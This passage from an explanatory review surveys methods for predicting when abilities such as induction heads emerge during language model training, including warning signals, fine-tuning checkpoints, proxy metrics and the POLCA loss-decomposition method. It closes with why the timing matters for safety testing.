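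The fixed delay of 975 steps worked for a wider model and for a new language of the first kind, but not for other learning rates or batch sizes. Halving either made the delay about 2.3 times as long. The equation of Aoyama and colleagues has no term for the learning rate, so it has this problem too. Across 80 runs, however, the warning came about 84% of the way to the ability's appearance. Howe therefore multiplied the date of the warning by 1.19, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36, to predict when the ability would appear. The true date fell within this range in all five runs at a new learning rate.

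Howe does not explain why the fraction is stable, but the three-weight model of Muşat and colleagues offers a partial explanation, based on a calculation that is in neither paper. The same rate governs both slow weights, so each weight reaches a given size after a fixed fraction of the wait. For example, the previous-token weight reaches 1 after 84% of it. This matches Howe's figure only by coincidence, because Howe's threshold applies to attention, not to the weight itself. In a context of 128 tokens, the model's attention to the previous token would reach 0.10 only after about 98% of the wait.

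Dong used the previous-token head to predict when induction appears in public models. After fitting one constant on five Pythia models, Dong predicted the date in six others with a median error of 5%. A single attention score at step 512 gave a median error of 12.8%. The test is weaker than it appears because five of the six models were also Pythia models, trained on deduplicated data. Howe found that five sets of Pythia models all learned to copy at about the same point, as expected from their identical batch size and context length. Guessing the same date for every model might therefore have worked well.

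For the same Pythia models, the equation of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction will appear at about step 400. Howe found almost no induction at step 512 and a fully formed induction head at step 1,000, so the prediction is somewhat early.

### Fine-tuning reveals some abilities early

Another way to predict the date doesn't require knowing the circuit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that performed near chance when given a few examples in the prompt. They fine-tuned these checkpoints on the task with different amounts of data. The fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher pretraining loss, which means earlier in training, and more data moved this point earlier. The researchers extrapolated this trend back to the few examples in a prompt to predict the loss at which the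 ability would appear without fine-tuning.

On all four tasks, the predicted loss for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters was within 0.1 nats (the unit of the loss) of the true loss. The method could predict up to about four times the compute ahead for school mathematics problems and a broad knowledge test, but only about twice ahead for common-sense questions and judging grammar.

An error of 0.1 nats can still matter, because a small drop in loss can require a much larger model. For a hard programming test, Snell and colleagues predicted that LLaMA 2 models would begin to succeed at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter version, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters. They do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or reveals an ability the model already has. If an ability depends on an attention pattern that has not yet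 formed, fine-tuning could help by rewarding that pattern much more often than ordinary text does.

Later work has forecast much further ahead, but it predicts scores rather than dates. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave a model worked solutions and measured how well it predicted each token. One measure was how often the model's top five guesses included the next token. Using the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's training, they forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for those from compute. Their method was the most accurate on five of the ten tests. However, it fits a smooth curve, so it cannot predict when a sudden jump will come.

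### Finding jumps hidden in the loss

These methods all start with a known ability. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, instead searched for abilities that are hidden in the total loss. Their method, POLCA, first finds the directions in which the loss has the most curvature at successive checkpoints. It then estimates how much each movement of the weights along these directions changed the loss on each example. The main term is the slope of the example's loss in that direction times the distance the weights moved, and a second term corrects for curvature. Adding up these changes over training gives a curve for each example and direction, and POLCA groups examples with similar curves.

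Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a 9-million-parameter Transformer that added three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer, but not the cases that required carrying a 1. Only 51% of the examples in the best group involved carrying, compared with 97% when they used POLCA. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA's groups corresponded to grammatical constructions. Some of these groups showed sudden changes while the ordinary loss stayed smooth.

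In the addition task, about 36% of POLCA's groups had a "hidden breakthrough" after the total loss had flattened. But the definition uses the moment when a curve speeds up most, and every curve has such a moment, even a gradual one. The percentage is therefore better evidence of when the groups improved than of how suddenly they did.

POLCA is applied to a finished run, because it uses checkpoints from the whole of training and discards directions that did not lower the loss overall. It could still show which examples to monitor in a later run. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect the curvature calculations and the number of checkpoints to be the main obstacles to using it on large models.

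### Knowing what to measure

Zucchet and colleagues point out that researchers can usually construct a measure of hidden progress only after the ability has appeared. The previous-token head is a useful warning sign because researchers had already worked out the mechanism of induction heads in trained models. For a new ability, nobody may know which heads to watch. Researchers can look for a candidate head in a small model that already has the ability, but this helps only if the larger model learns the same circuit.

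Searching for a warning sign without this knowledge can mislead. In experiments on grokking, Howe found a measure that did not require knowing the correct answers and seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in new runs. Howe concluded that it had mostly detected the interventions used to shift when the ability appeared, not the approaching ability. Other measures change too late, as attention did when Baherwani and colleagues studied a task with a few relevant bits.

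The pretraining loss is easier to monitor. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that researchers might find loss thresholds at which certain kinds of abilities tend to appear, which would let developers prepare tests in advance. However, Patel and colleagues note that models with similar losses can have very different abilities.

### Why the date matters for safety tests

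A model tested during a plateau can look incapable shortly before it gains an ability. In a harmless example, Howe found that the Pythia models had almost no advantage in predicting repeated random sequences at step 512, but a large one at step 1,000, the next checkpoint tested. The interval between the two checkpoints was about 0.3% of the full training run.

Lavie and colleagues warn that if abilities appear without an earlier signal, a model could move abruptly into a higher risk class before anyone has prepared. Snell and colleagues similarly note that policymakers need time to plan for dangerous abilities. Dong contrasts forecasting with current safety frameworks, which test models repeatedly and react to the results. Fine-tuning a checkpoint that seems to lack an ability may give some warning, but a failure after fine-tuning does not prove that the ability is far away.

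No published escape-time formula has yet predicted when a complex ability would appear in a frontier model. Howe's method would need a known warning sign for that ability. Measuring its false alarms would also need comparison runs in which the ability cannot appear, but developers of frontier models usually have only one full-sized run.

Even in small models, knowing when an induction head forms is not enough to predict when a more complex skill will appear. Dong tested whether Pythia models could learn new labels from examples in the prompt. Models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters gained this skill at about step 3,900, after roughly five times as many steps as induction took. The 160-million-parameter model took about 12,400 steps, and the 70-million-parameter model had not learned it when training ended at step 143,000.
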